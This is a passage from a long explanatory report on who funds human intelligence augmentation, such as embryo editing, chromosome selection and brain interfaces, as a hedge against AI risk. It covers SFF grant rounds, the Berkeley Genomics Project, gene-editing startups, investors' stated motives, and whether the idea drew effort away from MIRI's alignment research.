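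His most detailed suggestions are for reprogenetics. They include research on the chemical marks in eggs and sperm, techniques for moving and sorting chromosomes, devices that handle single cells in tiny channels, stem-cell culture, gene editing and statistical genetics. He looks for neglected work that would complete a technology when combined with well-funded, advancing fields. This partly answers the worry that a small donor would only pay for work that companies would do anyway.

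For methods that act on adults, he mostly wants to know whether they could work at all. He doesn't know how to speed up progress on brain interfaces, but would like someone to work out what an interface would have to do to make a person much more intelligent. One idea is that evolution devoted much of the human brain to long-distance wiring, so artificial connections might help too. He is also open to bold proposals for returning adult neurons to a younger, more adaptable state, though he sees a large risk of damaging a person's existing mind or causing mental illness.

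He would also support better tests for real gains in intelligence. These would be worth funding in a small round because they would help every method of making adults smarter.

One reader asked whether the round would consider AI tools that improve people's abilities. Benson-Tilsen, who couldn't speak for SFF, said he was open to the idea in principle but that it would have to meet a high burden of proof. He said he might be interested in software such as content filtering that lets groups reason more sanely.

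He also invited applications on governance, public advocacy and fundraising, including a survey of what would have to happen before large funders gave much more. He thinks a project that ignored ethics and public opinion would betray society and would probably fail, because it would lose talent, money and political support. He wanted people to study how strong augmentation affects the risk from AGI, and thinks his own essays leave a lot of work to do on that question. He isn't sure of the answer, so a few careful studies might be worth more than another laboratory project.

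Applications closed on 8 July 2026, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. Searches in late November found no list of recipients or amounts for this round or for the Main Round, whose results SFF had expected in September. The $2 million to $4 million is therefore still a plan, apart from any Speculation Grants already made.

### One company in the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had no theme round for enhancement in 2025, but advocates of augmentation had some influence over the money. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations totaling $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

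AI work received about $29.4 million, or 86%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 funding, and biosecurity received about $2.6 million. The rest went to causes including longevity, forecasting and fertility. These figures come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum that sorts the 89 recommended organisations by their work in the previous two years. Because some organisations do several kinds of work, the figure for each cause is the average of a low and a high estimate.

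The fertility item is probably Ovelle Bio, a company that received $667,000 for general support. Fertility research can be useful for reprogenetics, and Benson-Tilsen's list of relevant fields includes the formation of eggs and sperm. But someone could also fund a fertility company to help people have children. Neither SFF nor the recommenders have published a reason for the grant, so it is unclear whether it counts as money for augmentation.

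Ovelle was an unusual choice, but its total of $667,000 was more than the $548,000 for METR. The Main Track's panel recommended $559,000 of this, the panel's seventh-largest sum. The other $108,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages the estimates of all twelve people in the round. Ovelle had already received $305,000 of the total as a Speculation Grant.

Ovelle's grant was also the most contested. SFF marks recommendations that panel members publicly disendorse, and Ovelle is the only organisation with two or more disendorsements; only one other on the list has any. The Freedom and Fairness panels recommended nothing for Ovelle. A majority vote might well have rejected the grant, so it shows how the S-Process treats a project that some people like very much.

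The published figures combine the views of six people, two of them anonymous, so they don't show who the enthusiast was. Soares is an obvious guess, given what he has written about augmentation.

Panels in the same round recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, more than twice as much as for Ovelle. The panel that included Soares and Bourgon recommended only $46,000 of this, and the three-person Freedom Track, which included Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended the other $1,561,000. Tallinn promised $1,392,000 of the total as matching money, which MIRI could claim only if it raised an equal amount from other donors by the end of 2025. MIRI had changed its strategy in 2024, so this money mainly supported the campaign for a halt.

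The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also simulated what its panels would have recommended with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists every organisation whose recommended funding would have risen by at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of its original request. Ovelle isn't on the list, so the panels would have added little or nothing to its grant even with a budget over 40% larger. No organisation on the list is recognisably working on augmentation, though many entries name only the charity that receives the money, which may be hosting a smaller project.

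### Individual donors and the Berkeley Genomics Project

The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded with Rachel Reid, does not appear among the 2025 recommendations. Donors' reasons are clearer from its appeal on Manifund, where many of them explained in the comments why they gave. Benson-Tilsen asked for up to two years' salary and money to pay researchers and run events. Asked on the form about other funding, he answered "$0 from nowhere" and said he was living on his savings. He wrote that the minimum funding alone would let him keep his apartment for another month.

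The appeal has raised an unconfirmed total of about $106,500 since it opened in 2025. One donor, Rafe Kennedy, gave $7,000 for reasons close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. He thinks the best hope is to stop developing AI for a long time, and that people should also prepare for what comes after a pause. He expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, but thinks AI progress might stall or people might manage to slow it down.

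Kennedy estimated that sufficiently smart people, if they grew up in time, would cut existential risk by about half. If the risk would otherwise be 75%, as Dai's figures imply, that is a reduction of more than 37 percentage points, much larger than the ten points used earlier to work out the value of a ten-year speed-up. Kennedy's estimate is also a guess, and he said he was relying heavily on Benson-Tilsen for the technical side.

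Kennedy gave the money despite serious doubts. He noted that most people interested in reprogenetics want to create children only a little smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thought this wise, because genetic predictions probably fail at greater extremes, but feared that such children would help AI development nearly as much as they helped alignment. He wrote that John von Neumann had more raw intelligence than the founders of the AI-risk field and might still have worked on making AI more powerful. He also wanted someone to check that a child was not predicted to be unusually cruel or domineering. He was reassured by his impression that Benson-Tilsen would stop if he found good enough arguments against the project.

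Other supporters had different motives. Dusan Nesic thought reprogenetics was the main way to reach a good future if AGI takes a long time or never comes, and he also wanted his own children to be as smart as possible. Rahul Swaminathan thought a plausible alternative to AI could make a pause easier to accept. Kaarel Hänni wanted humanity to keep becoming smarter itself instead of building "an alien god", and hoped smarter people would see why they should not build one.

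Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure he agreed with Hänni. He thought ten geniuses in a basement might in principle solve alignment, while persuading the whole world to stop AI research would involve millions of people. He also argued that a technical solution remains urgent if AI development continues but AGI proves hard to build. His donors were therefore paying for at least two strategies, one that depends on a halt and one that could succeed without one.

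### Smaller funds and the largest foundation

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has worked with the AI Futures Project, runs ACX Grants, which supports many causes besides AI. In 2024 it backed Aleksandr Putilin's attempt to replicate and extend experiments on brain entrainment, which uses rhythmic stimulation to influence brain activity. The project raised $32,500, according to its Manifund listing, which doesn't connect the work with AI. If such stimulation improved learning, it would be a mild form of augmentation for adults.

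The next list, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), covers 42 grants out of 654 applications. It does not appear to include an augmentation project, although Alexander kept a few grants secret at the recipients' request. Two of the public grants might make many children slightly more capable by ordinary means. David Carel received $150,000 to help put air purifiers in schools, partly because some research links cleaner air with higher test scores, and $50,000 went to safer recycling of lead batteries in the Philippines. Alexander justified both as public health measures.

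The Long-Term Future Fund used to be a natural place to ask for money for an early, speculative project. From 2017 onwards it made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total and a little over $40,000 each on average. It is now closing, and its replacement, described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, will concentrate on technical AI safety and AI governance, with a small minority of grants for subjects such as digital sentience. The new managers neither name human enhancement as a focus nor exclude it, and they want to hear about ideas that nobody has thought to request. With seed money of about $1 million and typical grants below $150,000, they could help a newcomer write a research plan but could not pay for much laboratory biology.

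The Foresight Institute received $175,000 from SFF in 2025 and also makes grants itself. Neurotechnology is one of its permanent subjects. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered funding, office space and computing power to projects that use AI for science and safety, with applications due by 31 October 2026. A researcher working on brain interfaces might fit, though the institute favours projects built around AI whose researchers want to work from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

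Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, could outspend all these funders with one decision. In 2026 it raised its planned support for the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends by $825 million, to $1 billion, an increase more than five times the roughly $146 million that SFF announced in all its rounds from 2019 to 2025. It is unclear what work on human enhancement Coefficient Giving has funded or declined, if any. The lack of a well-known programme would not mean that it opposes the idea, since it may have considered augmentation privately or never received a suitable proposal.

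### How much it comes to

The table lists the grants and commitments plausibly connected to augmentation. Only the HSEE round and the donations to the Berkeley Genomics Project have a stated motive related to AI.

| Funder | Year | Sum | Project | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | 2026 | $2 million to $4 million planned | HSEE theme round, recipients not yet known | To help humans keep pace with AI |
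| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | 2025 | $667,000 | Ovelle Bio | None published |
| Individual donors on Manifund | Since 2025 | About $106,500, unconfirmed | Berkeley Genomics Project | Varied, including smarter people to solve alignment |
| ACX Grants | 2024 | $32,500 | Replication of brain entrainment experiments | None connected with AI |

Ovelle's grant was 1.9% of what SFF recommended in 2025. About $44 went to AI organisations for every dollar that went to Ovelle. If the recommenders supported Ovelle only for fertility reasons, augmentation's share of that round was probably close to zero.

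The HSEE round would be 10% of SFF's 2026 budget if every round paid out the middle of its range, about five times the 2025 share. It could be as little as 5% or as much as 18%, depending on how much each round pays out. The share spent on enhancing intelligence could be smaller, because the panel can also support enhancements of the body and philosophical work.

The share of all AI-risk money is much smaller, though nobody can calculate it precisely without the largest funders' full grant lists. The three completed items in the table total about $800,000, which is something like a tenth of one percent of the LessWrong guess of just under €1.2 billion for the whole field over twenty years.

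The HSEE round would multiply the known total several times over, but GeneSmith thought significant progress would take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At a hypothetical price of $100 million for each year of speed-up, $3 million would bring the first augmented researchers forward by eleven days. The round could achieve more if it pays for a neglected step that attracts larger investors, and Benson-Tilsen hopes to find one.

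## The organisations that took the idea up

Donors motivated by AI risk have so far given about $800,000 to work that might lead to augmentation. In 2025 one company, Preventive, raised $30 million to study how to edit human embryos safely. Its investors have mostly cited health rather than Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons, so their investment is not strong evidence of support for the proposal.

The Berkeley Genomics Project is the only organisation in the table that gives reducing AI risk as its ultimate purpose. The founders of Bootstrap Bio, a company, also started out of worry about AI, but they had to offer investors something else. The other three aim to prevent disease, and it was journalists who connected them with AI risk.

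| Organisation | Founders | Money | Stated aim | AI risk as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Genomics Project | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Rachel Reid | About $106,500 in donations, unconfirmed | Safe, accessible and powerful reprogenetics | Yes, in its appeal to donors |
| Bootstrap Bio (closed in late 2025) | Chase Denecke, Ben Korpan | Sought $8 million, amount raised unknown | Genetic enhancement, including intelligence | Yes, in the founders' essays |
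| Preventive | Lucas Harrington, Matt Krisiloff | $30 million | Correcting serious genetic conditions | Not among its stated aims |
| Manhattan Genomics (closed in March 2026) | Cathy Tie, Eriona Hysolli | Undisclosed | Ending genetic disease | Not among its stated aims |
| Origin Genomics | Cathy Tie | Unknown | Repairing disease-causing genes in embryos | Not among its stated aims |

### The Berkeley Genomics Project

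Benson-Tilsen started the project in late 2024 and runs it with Rachel Reid, who focuses on events. It has no connection with the University of California, Berkeley, although he was once a doctoral student there. He told potential donors on Manifund that he had no track record with similar projects. He had spent about three years reading, writing and raising money for other people's work, and in 2025 he wrote a book on methods for engineering the genomes of future children.

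In his appeal to donors, he calls reducing existential risk the "supersupergoal", speeding up progress on strong augmentation the "supergoal", and speeding up genetic technology the project's own goal. The mission statement on the project's website includes only the last of these, promising safe, accessible and powerful genetic engineering for humanity. It doesn't mention AI, so a geneticist or a prospective parent could agree with all of it without being interested in alignment.

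Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Benson-Tilsen as saying that AI was "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He told its reporter that he hoped a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing this.

The project plans to make the public case for the technology, work out how to develop it safely and make it widely available, discuss ethical rules and regulation with scientists and officials, and put funders in touch with researchers and entrepreneurs. None of this requires a laboratory. Benson-Tilsen hopes to draw money and political support from technology optimists and humanists as well as people who worry about extinction.

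He chose this kind of work because he thinks the field has a "cold-start problem", in which funding, regulation, scientific progress and public discussion each depend on the others to get started. For example, investors may hesitate to back a technique that the law forbids, and legislators have little reason to change the law for a technique that nobody has developed. If he is right, bringing these people together could achieve more than a small grant to one laboratory, though it is much harder to tell whether it has worked.

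In its first year the project held several talks, a small conference in April 2025 with six speakers, and a larger summit in June. It also published a roadmap of the routes to strong reprogenetics. By spring 2026 it had finished the first of about three planned reports on chromosome selection, a method that would build an embryo's genome from the best-scoring chromosomes of several cells. In GeneSmith's version, described in *How to Make Superbabies*, tiny instruments would move chromosomes from different sperm into one egg.

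Benson-Tilsen wants donors to pay for neglected steps such as chromosome selection. GeneSmith thought this method could avoid the epigenetic problem with laboratory-grown cells, but knew of almost no research on it. GeneSmith guessed that a year's work and $1 million to $3 million would at least show whether it was promising.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that if the project fails, the most likely result is that nothing especially useful happens beyond a few helpful articles and perhaps some unkind ones in the press. Apart from AGI arriving first, he says the project might fail because there is little philanthropic money to attract, because it can't reach the money there is, or because the law stays as restrictive as it is now or gets worse.

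### The summits at Lighthaven

The Reproductive Frontiers Summit in June 2025 lasted three days and drew about 100 people. It took place at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as a base for the rationalist community around LessWrong. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that he wanted investors to talk to companies, scientists to talk to entrepreneurs, and parents to learn about the science. Participants discussed embryo editing, embryo selection and what it is like to grow up exceptionally gifted.

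Most of the speakers came from outside AI safety. They included George Church, a Harvard geneticist, who spoke by video; Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who has strongly criticised the first use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy; and Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos. Hsu told the audience that future historians would highlight the meeting as part of the moment when humans took control of their own evolution. He wrote afterwards that embryo editing was much closer than he had thought. He is an enthusiast, but his reaction is a small sign that people in the industry learned something new at the meeting.

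Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, argued that editing embryos has hardly any medical use, because couples can nearly always avoid a serious genetic disease by screening their embryos. He guessed that 99% of the people in the room would want a smarter baby, or something similar. Nobody counted, and wanting a smarter baby is an ordinary parental wish that need not involve AI. But Benson-Tilsen's plan relies on such wishes, because he doesn't think anyone should have children for the sake of alignment.

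The organisers asked people not to reveal who had attended, though they later published some of the talks. Several participants told Undark that the guests included a blogger known as Cremieux Recueil, whom the magazine calls a race science enthusiast. Benson-Tilsen would neither confirm nor deny that he was there. Guests like this make it harder for the project to convince outsiders that it rejects eugenics.

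Afterwards, 27 people, about a quarter of the participants, rated the summit. They gave it 8.8 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the next one, 8 for the talks and 8.9 for the conversations. These are good scores, but people who enjoyed an event are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The scores also don't show whether anyone made an investment or started an experiment because of the meeting.

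The project arranged a second summit at Lighthaven for 16 to 18 June 2026, with experts on genetic prediction, embryo editing, making eggs and sperm from other cells, artificial wombs, and regulation. How it went is unclear.

The organisers wrote in their invitation, *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley*, that the field of reprogenetics "is not for intelligence amplification, existential risk reduction, or anything about AGI". They think the field exists for children and their families, and that society has no right to use people's choices about having children, or the children themselves, for its own purposes. They defend augmentation as a personal reason for working in the field, but tell readers who come because of existential risk to stay out until they can keep that motive separate from the field's purpose and put the children first.

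This constrains the AI strategy. If most parents want healthy children of ordinary intelligence, the project should help them have those children, even though some donors gave money to reduce the danger from AI. A donor who cares only about alignment could reasonably be disappointed. But without the constraint, opponents could fairly say that the project wants to breed children for a job, and the technology would probably lose the public support it needs.

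### Bootstrap Bio

Denecke and Korpan wrote *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* on LessWrong as GeneSmith and kman, and founded Bootstrap Bio at about the same time. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025) reported in *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* that Denecke was chief executive and Korpan chief technology officer. The company hired a chief scientist, opened a laboratory and then switched from adults to embryos. GeneSmith explained on Reddit that superbabies began to look faster and simpler once the founders added up the time needed to solve all the problems with adults.

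The two essays describe augmentation as a way to get alignment solved. On its website, the company described something more like a consumer product. It aimed to make genetic technology "as ubiquitous (and unremarkable) as eyeglasses", and asked why only smart people should have access to smart genes.

The business case in *How to Make Superbabies* hardly depends on AI either. GeneSmith named a market for most of the technologies. Eggs made from stem cells would help couples who can't produce enough of their own. Editing many genes at once would help researchers, makers of gene therapies and, if human embryos proved too difficult, cattle breeders. Edited cattle could resist disease better, give more milk or turn feed into beef more efficiently. AI comes up near the end, after GeneSmith has argued that even investors with no interest in improving the human race would see some value in the work.

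Founders motivated by AI risk would probably all have to offer investors some other product to pay for the early work. If people made smarter solved alignment, everyone would benefit, but a company couldn't charge for that. The benefit would also come more than twenty years after the first investment. The company may end up concentrating on the other product.

Bootstrap Bio did not get that far. It was looking for $8 million to show that it could make dozens or hundreds of edits in stem cells, when the record was about ten. It also needed a way to turn the edited cells into an embryo. GeneSmith's favourite candidate was super-SOX, an altered protein that helps return cells to an embryo-like state. In one line of mouse cells it led to live births 90% of the time, a higher rate than natural conception. Testing it in monkeys would cost about $4 million, but a year after the super-SOX paper came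 out, GeneSmith had raised only about $100,000 for the scientist who developed it.

Denecke told Mother Jones that the company had closed because it ran out of funding. The Center for Genetics and Society, an organisation critical of embryo editing, reposted part of a WIRED article that dates the closure to late 2025. The company had told investors it might start human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, but it is unclear whether it meant trials on adults or embryos.

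Ovelle, which received $667,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is trying to make eggs from stem cells. If it succeeds, an edited stem cell could become an egg, which would supply half of the child's DNA. GeneSmith liked Ovelle's approach best because it directly supplies the chemical signals an egg needs, and so might avoid the long natural maturing process. GeneSmith guessed that $50 million could bring the technology forward by about a year. At that rate, the fund's money would bring it forward by about five days, though early money may well achieve more per dollar.

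### Companies that aim to prevent disease

Lucas Harrington, the co-founder of Preventive, earned his doctorate in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and later co-founded another gene-editing company with her. His partner at Preventive is Matt Krisiloff, who runs Conception, which is also trying to make human eggs in the laboratory. According to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Harrington wants to find out whether the newest tools can "safely and responsibly" correct devastating genetic conditions in future children. An MIT Technology Review article, reposted in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes his $30 million as the largest known investment in heritable gene editing.

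Cathy Tie announced her company, first called Manhattan Project, in August 2025. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work openly and "with good intentions". Mullin (2025), in *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, describes the company's aim as ending genetic disease. By then the company was called Manhattan Genomics and had announced several scientific advisers. Tie said it closed in March 2026 because of a conflict between the founders.

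Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that the company was using cells in New York to test its method for repairing defective genes.

Some scientists doubt that preventing disease is the real motive. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mother Jones that the companies' "sole purpose is 'baby improvement'". A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which Undark cites, gives his view some support. It estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would be sure to pass a disease on to every embryo. Other couples can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one.

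A company could still have medical reasons. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with those rare couples, but could imagine later helping women who produce too few embryos to reject any. Such couples are also more common in sub-Saharan Africa, where a 2020 report by scientific academies suggested that thousands might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. In any case, Urnov's suspicion concerns enhancement, not AI, and a company could secretly hope to sell cleverer children without any interest in alignment.

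The companies might help the AI strategy without intending to. GeneSmith's plan for a 50-point gain requires about 500 edits, far more than correcting a single mutation does. But a company that learned to edit embryos reliably would solve problems that any later project would also face. For example, editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and because doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check, an embryo can pass the test and still contain mistakes.

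Success could also change the law that constrains all these companies. Every year the US Congress adds a clause to its spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. This makes it effectively illegal to start a pregnancy with one, though private laboratories may still do research. Many other countries also forbid such pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics wanted Congress to revise the clause, while Preventive has considered working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

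A company that moved too fast could do as much harm as a successful one would do good. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for three years. The leading scientific bodies still consider embryo editing unsafe for human pregnancies. Berry told the Lighthaven audience that a well-funded team could probably get edited embryos implanted abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies thought it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. If they are right, clinical use would begin well after 2035, and the children would be old enough for alignment research in the late 2050s at the earliest.

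### What the investors say

Mother Jones has claimed that the idea of creating "superbabies" to stop a hostile AI is attracting money from the billionaires who funded the AI boom. It named Peter Thiel, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. All of them have invested heavily in AI and backed companies in what the magazine calls genetic optimisation. But these investments are weak evidence that they see genetic optimisation as a defence against AI.

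Armstrong has explained his views most fully. Business Standard (2025) reported that he thinks editing could produce children who have stronger bones and are less prone to heart disease. He argues that it is easier to correct a few cells in an embryo than many cells after a disease has developed. He has also imagined a fertility clinic that combines laboratory-made eggs, embryo selection, editing and artificial wombs. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans*, he has held dinners for scientists and possible investors. He does not mention AI in any of these statements.

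Altman's case is less clear. He and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, invested in Preventive. In 2017 he wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen. He thought that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. GeneSmith uses the same metaphor of a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control, to describe the future that superbabies are meant to prevent. So Altman has at least thought of enhancement as a response to AI, but he wrote this eight years before Preventive existed, and the company aims to correct disease.

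Thiel used to fund MIRI, and his venture firm led a $3.5 million investment in Nucleus, which screens embryos for disease risks and IQ. He also supported Cathy Tie when she was 18, but that was for a company that analysed mutations, years before she turned to embryo editing. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, traces his interest to a cousin who died at 15, probably of an undiagnosed heart disorder. Mother Jones doesn't quote Thiel, Andreessen or Buterin on why they invested.

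The magazine's explanation is transhumanism, the philosophy that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. That explanation fits the investors better than fear of AI does. A transhumanist may want smarter children and smarter machines for the same reason, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter children because they fear AI.

The $36.5 billion that the article reports these startups received in 2024 must include investment in a much wider industry, because it is more than 1,200 times the largest known investment in heritable editing. It therefore can't measure support for superbabies.

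Comparing Bootstrap Bio with Preventive also counts against the magazine's claim. Bootstrap Bio's founders, Denecke and Korpan, had publicly argued for superbabies as a defence against AI, and the company sought $8 million but closed for lack of money. Preventive's Harrington talked about disease and raised nearly four times that amount. The comparison is imperfect because Harrington had much stronger scientific credentials and a more modest technical aim. Still, if billionaires had been eager to pay for a defence against AI, Denecke and Korpan should have been among the first people they approached.

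Two investors do give AI as a reason. Malcolm Collins, a former venture capitalist who campaigns for higher birth rates, and his wife, Simone, were early backers of Bootstrap Bio. He told Mother Jones that either human intelligence will improve greatly or humanity is finished. He compared AI to a part of humanity that has pointed a gun at the rest and told them to prove their worth. The Collinses also had a second motive, since Simone Collins told Alexander and Swetlitz that they would consider editing their own embryos to reduce health risks. She would not say how much they had invested.

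The other is Jaan Tallinn, whose grant round for human enhancement exists because of AI. He also invested early in AI companies, so he fits the magazine's description better than anyone it named, but he gives most of his money to other work on AI risk.

Private investors could still influence what happens to the technology, whatever their reasons. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop them from taking over the work of a well-meaning company, he paused for a long time and said he hadn't thought much about it. This is a weak point in his plan because the plan depends on wide access, and the people paying for most of the technology will have a large say in its price and in which traits come first.

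### Merging with machines

Wealthy people are more likely to mention AI when they talk about brain interfaces than when they talk about genetics. Elon Musk has said for years that Neuralink's implants should eventually let people keep up with AI, although its first users have been people with paralysis. In Mother Jones, he made no such claim about genetics, which he reportedly avoided as a business because of what he called "the Hitler problem". Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, another brain-interface company, whose name recalls the merger he wrote about in 2017.

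Musk and Altman, who lead companies that build advanced AI, want people to be able to live with powerful AI, whereas MIRI wants nobody to build it yet. An interface might keep people economically useful by letting them work faster with AI systems, which is close to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's reason for supporting enhancement. It would do little for alignment unless it also improved people's judgement.

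## Whether it drew effort from alignment research and AI policy

Some people who expect little from augmentation think it is a distraction that could take money and researchers away from alignment, confuse the public case for a halt, or damage the reputation of everyone who works on AI risk. One reader of *New cause area* called augmentation "a highly indirect strategy" and thought working directly on alignment was more tractable.

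Donors worried about AI have spent too little on augmentation to have left other work short of money. Even the 2026 round for human self-enhancement takes money from alignment research only if Jaan Tallinn would otherwise have spent it there. In that case, $3 million, the middle of the round's range, could have paid for about 70 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's former average size. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened the round alongside rounds of the same size for climate change and animal welfare, which suggests that Tallinn wanted to spend some money outside his usual AI grants anyway.

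Few people have left alignment research to work on augmentation. If three had left a field of 3,000, it would have lost 0.1% of its people. But one critic guessed that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed an original approach to alignment, and losing one of them would shrink that group by 5 to 10%. Benson-Tilsen might be one of them, but he doubted that he was smart enough to solve the problem, so by his own account alignment may not have lost much.

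Advice could draw more effort from alignment research than hiring could. Yudkowsky and Soares think people of present-day ability should not work on technical alignment, and a student who believes them might give it up without ever taking up biology. One reader of MIRI's January 2024 strategy update thought that MIRI's "giving up" had probably hurt the community by severely demoralising young, motivated people who might have worked toward a solution. Another replied that this was a good thing to do if the solutions really are out of reach, and that MIRI should do what it thinks works, not what it thinks doesn't work "but might trick others into trying anyway". The second reader had also found MIRI's change demoralising but planned to keep working, and didn't begrudge MIRI its decision after it had seriously tried for five to ten years.

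The reply is right that MIRI should be honest about its pessimism, but nobody seems to have counted how many people stopped working on alignment because of it. The update said giving up would be a mistake, though the footnote about Yudkowsky and Soares's views must have made that hard to believe.

### MIRI's choices after 2022

MIRI is a good test of whether augmentation diverted effort, because its two best-known members wanted humanity to work on augmentation instead of alignment. MIRI itself chose to work on communications and policy. Its end-of-year update for 2024 described several new teams for this work, and the institute had about two years of reserves. Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in 2025. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a staff member wrote that the institute intended to try things unlike its past work, and cited the book as a little evidence that it could succeed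 at something new.

Readers of the strategy update asked why MIRI wasn't funding augmentation. One thought that MIRI mainly lacked research ideas, and that augmentation was a huge one that other grantmakers were neglecting. This reader suggested GeneSmith and kman's plan for editing adult brains as a project ready for funding. Another asked whether MIRI would at least help explore methods that people could try quickly, cheaply and at acceptable risk.

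Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the second reader that he would be interested to hear about such methods, but that it seemed "pretty unlikely" to him that MIRI should pivot to working on them directly (*All of Malo's Comments + Replies*). He thought it made more sense to encourage others, to the extent that they agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky.

MIRI could have afforded to make a start. At around the same time, Bourgon put its reserves at about $20 million, after a couple of large cryptocurrency donations in 2021. GeneSmith later guessed that it would take $1 million to $3 million, or 5 to 15% of those reserves, to show whether chromosome selection was promising. Bourgon didn't give his reasons for staying out, but some are easy to guess. MIRI's staff were not biologists, they disagreed about augmentation, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought that it would fail without a halt. Still,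 the leading advocates' own institute judged that its money would do more good elsewhere, which is some evidence against the fear that augmentation will take over the field.

Belief in augmentation might have made it easier for MIRI to give up alignment research, since augmentation could produce better researchers later. The order of events suggests that this was at most a minor reason. Soares had declared the previous research push a failure in 2020, before MIRI said anything official about augmentation. When Bourgon took over in 2023, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, hadn't seen many hopeful paths. MIRI's stated reasons for changing its strategy would also have applied if nobody had proposed making people smarter.

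### Prior work for smarter successors

In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematical theory of idealised reasoners. According to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group whose money MIRI would handle, but decided a split made the most sense.

One reader was surprised that MIRI would not sponsor research on problems that somebody has to solve. They could see why the research no longer fitted an organisation that mostly campaigned for a pause, but argued that a pause is useful because people do something with the extra time. They added that even if the plan was "Pause and superbabies", MIRI would presumably want to give the superbabies as much prior work as possible. They also wondered how researchers such as Abram Demski would earn a living.

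This is a good argument even for people who are convinced that only augmented researchers can finish the job. In a 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen imagined ten stages of inquiry that take two years each. If ordinary researchers completed three of them while the children were growing up, the children would need 14 years instead of 20, and the halt could end six years sooner. Ordinary researchers could also save their successors time by showing which approaches fail. Yudkowsky could answer that people who can't tell real progress from bogus progress would hand over a mix of both, and that sorting it might take longer than starting again. That objection seems too pessimistic about mathematics, where a capable reader can check a proof regardless of what its author believed, but it is more convincing about the choice of which mathematics to do.

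A MIRI employee, called Rob by others in the thread, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He thought it was good that agent foundations research existed, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough combined hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. He described MIRI's main aims as making a halt more likely and improving the world's understanding of the situation, in case this helped someone find a better idea. He said MIRI was also open to other projects, whether or not they concerned alignment, and whether they would help most with a pause or without one.

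Augmentation would fit the category of non-alignment work that is valuable given a pause, but Rob didn't mention it. His answer does little to rebut the reader's point about prior work, because he explained why MIRI had stopped funding one programme but not why augmented researchers would have no use for it.

Another commenter proposed maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. On this view, delaying AGI by a year achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research during that year. To apply this to augmentation with invented numbers, suppose today's researchers produce one unit of progress a year and augmented researchers, who take over after 26 years, produce five. A 40-year halt then yields 26 units from the first group and 70 from the second. Dropping alignment research until the augmented researchers are ready would lose 26 of the 96 units,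 or about 27%. In a two-year halt, all the progress would come from today's researchers. Dropping the research loses nothing only if today's researchers produce nothing, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believes.

The team's later history was discouraging. One supporter wrote an open letter against MIRI's decision but never published it. After talking to the team, the supporter concluded that an independent home would be healthier, because the researchers could raise their own money and choose their own agendas. Several former MIRI researchers then applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a new umbrella organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), but AFFINE received relatively little money. When the supporter last described the researchers' situation, they still had no proper institutional home, and it looked as if they would have to apply for money separately.

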